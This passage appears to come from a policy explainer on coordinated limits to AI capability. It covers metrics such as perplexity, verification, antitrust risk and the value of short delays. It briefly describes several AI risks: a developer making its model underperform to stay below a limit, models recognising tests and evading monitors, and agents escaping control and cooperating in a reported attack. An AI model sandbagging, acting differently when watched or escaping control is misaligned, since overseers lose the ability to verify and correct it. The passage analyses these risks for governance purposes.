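Eight days later, Altman and Brockman's essay took up the proposal and added a more ambitious one, to limit how far AI can outstrip human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control a system they cannot begin to understand, even if its aims match their own. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing.

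In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called this "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. One missing detail is a unit for comparing models with people. The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ, but the score has no useful human equivalent. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models beat people at predicting the next token, so models passed humans on this measure years ago. The second principle is closer to an ordinary release rule and doesn't need a human benchmark.

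### Could anyone verify a common limit?

An outside evaluator could check a perplexity score by running secret text through a model and recording the probabilities it assigns. Microsoft has shown that scores from different companies can be comparable. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, which it described as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Microsoft ran the test itself, so this was not independent verification.

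Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte when companies use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.80 on each, for a total of 200. Another divides the same text into 200 longer tokens and its model scores 1.00 on each, also for a total of 200. The second model has a worse score per token but predicts the text equally well. Dividing each total by 1,000 bytes and converting to bits gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte.

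Evaluators would still need to know that they had the right model. Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but a developer close to a limit would want its model to score worse. It could submit an older copy, or train the model on less computer code so that it did worse at coding. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the submitted copy with the company's records of training runs and computing power. Embedded evaluators could do this, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. But they could not see a training run at a company that had never let them in.

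Monitorability would be harder to verify. Evaluators could plant examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor caught, but a model that recognised the test might behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests in the same range where he expects new abilities. The evidence for lifting a limit could therefore become less reliable just as developers approached that limit.

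Publishing the numbers would be useful even without an agreement, because competitors would have less need to guess who is ahead. thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its scores, or to explain why it prefers tests of capability and which ones it would use. He acknowledged a legal obstacle. Anthropic recently listed its shares and is in a "quiet period" until 14 December. Publishing a new technical figure during that period could expose it to claims that its prospectus omitted something important.

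### What competition law allows

Companies could try to create the missing penalty by contract, for instance by agreeing that whoever releases too early pays the others, but American competition law makes this risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. A statute that protects some joint research would only partly protect such a pact.

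Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money and replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The Indian Express compared the distinction to one between carmakers' decisions. Each carmaker is allowed to decide by itself to add a safety feature before building its next car, but carmakers are not allowed to agree that none of them will build a faster one.

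The endorsements may not amount to an agreement, because they included no speed, limit or date. They also did not stop releases. Freedom Bunker noted that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not promised to hold back any particular model, so the launches don't show that it broke a promise.

Loupia (2026) raised a European precedent in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement held back a technology that would have benefited the public. AI companies could argue that a joint safety minimum does the opposite. A ceiling on capability is harder to defend, because it deliberately holds back a product that customers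 want.

Pachocki's plan combines a common measurement with a common limit, and the two carry different legal risks. Publishing scores openly is fairly safe, though competitors who exchange sensitive plans in private could be investigated. Agreeing not to go below a particular score is much riskier. The safest option is for a government to set the limit, because companies would then be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

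Amodei wants a narrow antitrust exemption for some safety discussions, while Altman says companies can begin without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks more neutrally whether existing law can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Existing law probably can for shared tests and incident reports. A fixed limit on progress is a harder case, and companies would take a large risk by relying on winning in court afterwards.

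### How much time does a delay buy?

If competitors keep working, a developer can wait only until they catch up. Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He runs one of those laboratories and is arguing for a particular policy, so he has a stake in the estimate, but his company also has good reasons to follow its competitors closely.

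Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Against an American competitor three months behind, it would use up almost half. Anthropic could therefore delay once by this much and stay ahead, but repeated delays add up. As calculated earlier, a 75-day ban on using a new model for research sets progress back by 15 days if the model makes research 25 percent faster, and by 37.5 days if it doubles the speed. With three such bans a year, a six-month lead would last about four years in the first case and about 20 months in the second, if competitors kept the same pace.

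The lag also depends on the task, and an overall lag of several months can shrink to nothing for a particular kind of attack. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. But in Anthropic's tests in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found with the Amazon method.

The effect of a delay depends on where the danger comes from. If the developer might lose control of its own model, a six-week hold postpones that danger by six weeks and gives engineers time to improve the safeguards. But the hold does not change when a similar open model becomes available to criminals. Defenders gain more if they get restricted access during the lead than if nobody can use the model. When followers train on a leading model's answers, withholding the model may also slow them down, so the lead would shrink more slowly than these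 figures suggest.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that American companies' lead is too small for them to wait that long unless Chinese developers also slow down or fall further behind. He therefore wants both coordination with China and continued limits on exports. The state newspaper China Daily called the American plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". A country has little reason to accept inspections if it suspects that the export limits are meant to keep it behind.

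### The case against slowing down

The game assumes that both developers do better if both hold than if both release. People who think the dangers are exaggerated reject that assumption. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, described warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accepted that caution was warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic". If they are right, the payoff might be 4 if both release and only 3 if both hold, and a penalty would make everyone worse off.

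Huang sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so he has a financial interest in faster growth. His argument still deserves an answer, because the evidence for the worst outcomes is indirect. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could escape and cooperate in ways nobody had requested, but Amodei acknowledged that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The attack is good evidence that developers' controls can fail, but much weaker evidence that a failure could kill everyone.

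Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a new model sooner. Amodei's essay gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he hopes, many people could die because of a one-year delay. This is a stronger argument against a general slowdown than against holding back one model with a known fault, especially if medical researchers can use that model under supervision.

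Sacks thinks AI companies should manage the risks themselves. They have an incentive to do so, because they can lose customers and face lawsuits after an accident. But the incentive is too weak when most of the harm falls on other people, or when a company fears that a competitor will launch first.

Other opponents say that American restrictions would let China move ahead. This is a strong objection to a long delay by one country, but a weaker one to a delay of a few weeks, unless the American lead is much smaller than Amodei estimates. The objection also assumes that the leading country can control the AI it builds. If it can't, developing that AI first may cause an accident sooner.

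President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also quotes him asking on 14 September when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The French AI company Mistral, by contrast, suspects that some large companies want rules that favour them over their competitors. Either could be right, depending on the rule. An expensive review for every developer would protect the leaders, while a ceiling like Pachocki's would stop the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up.
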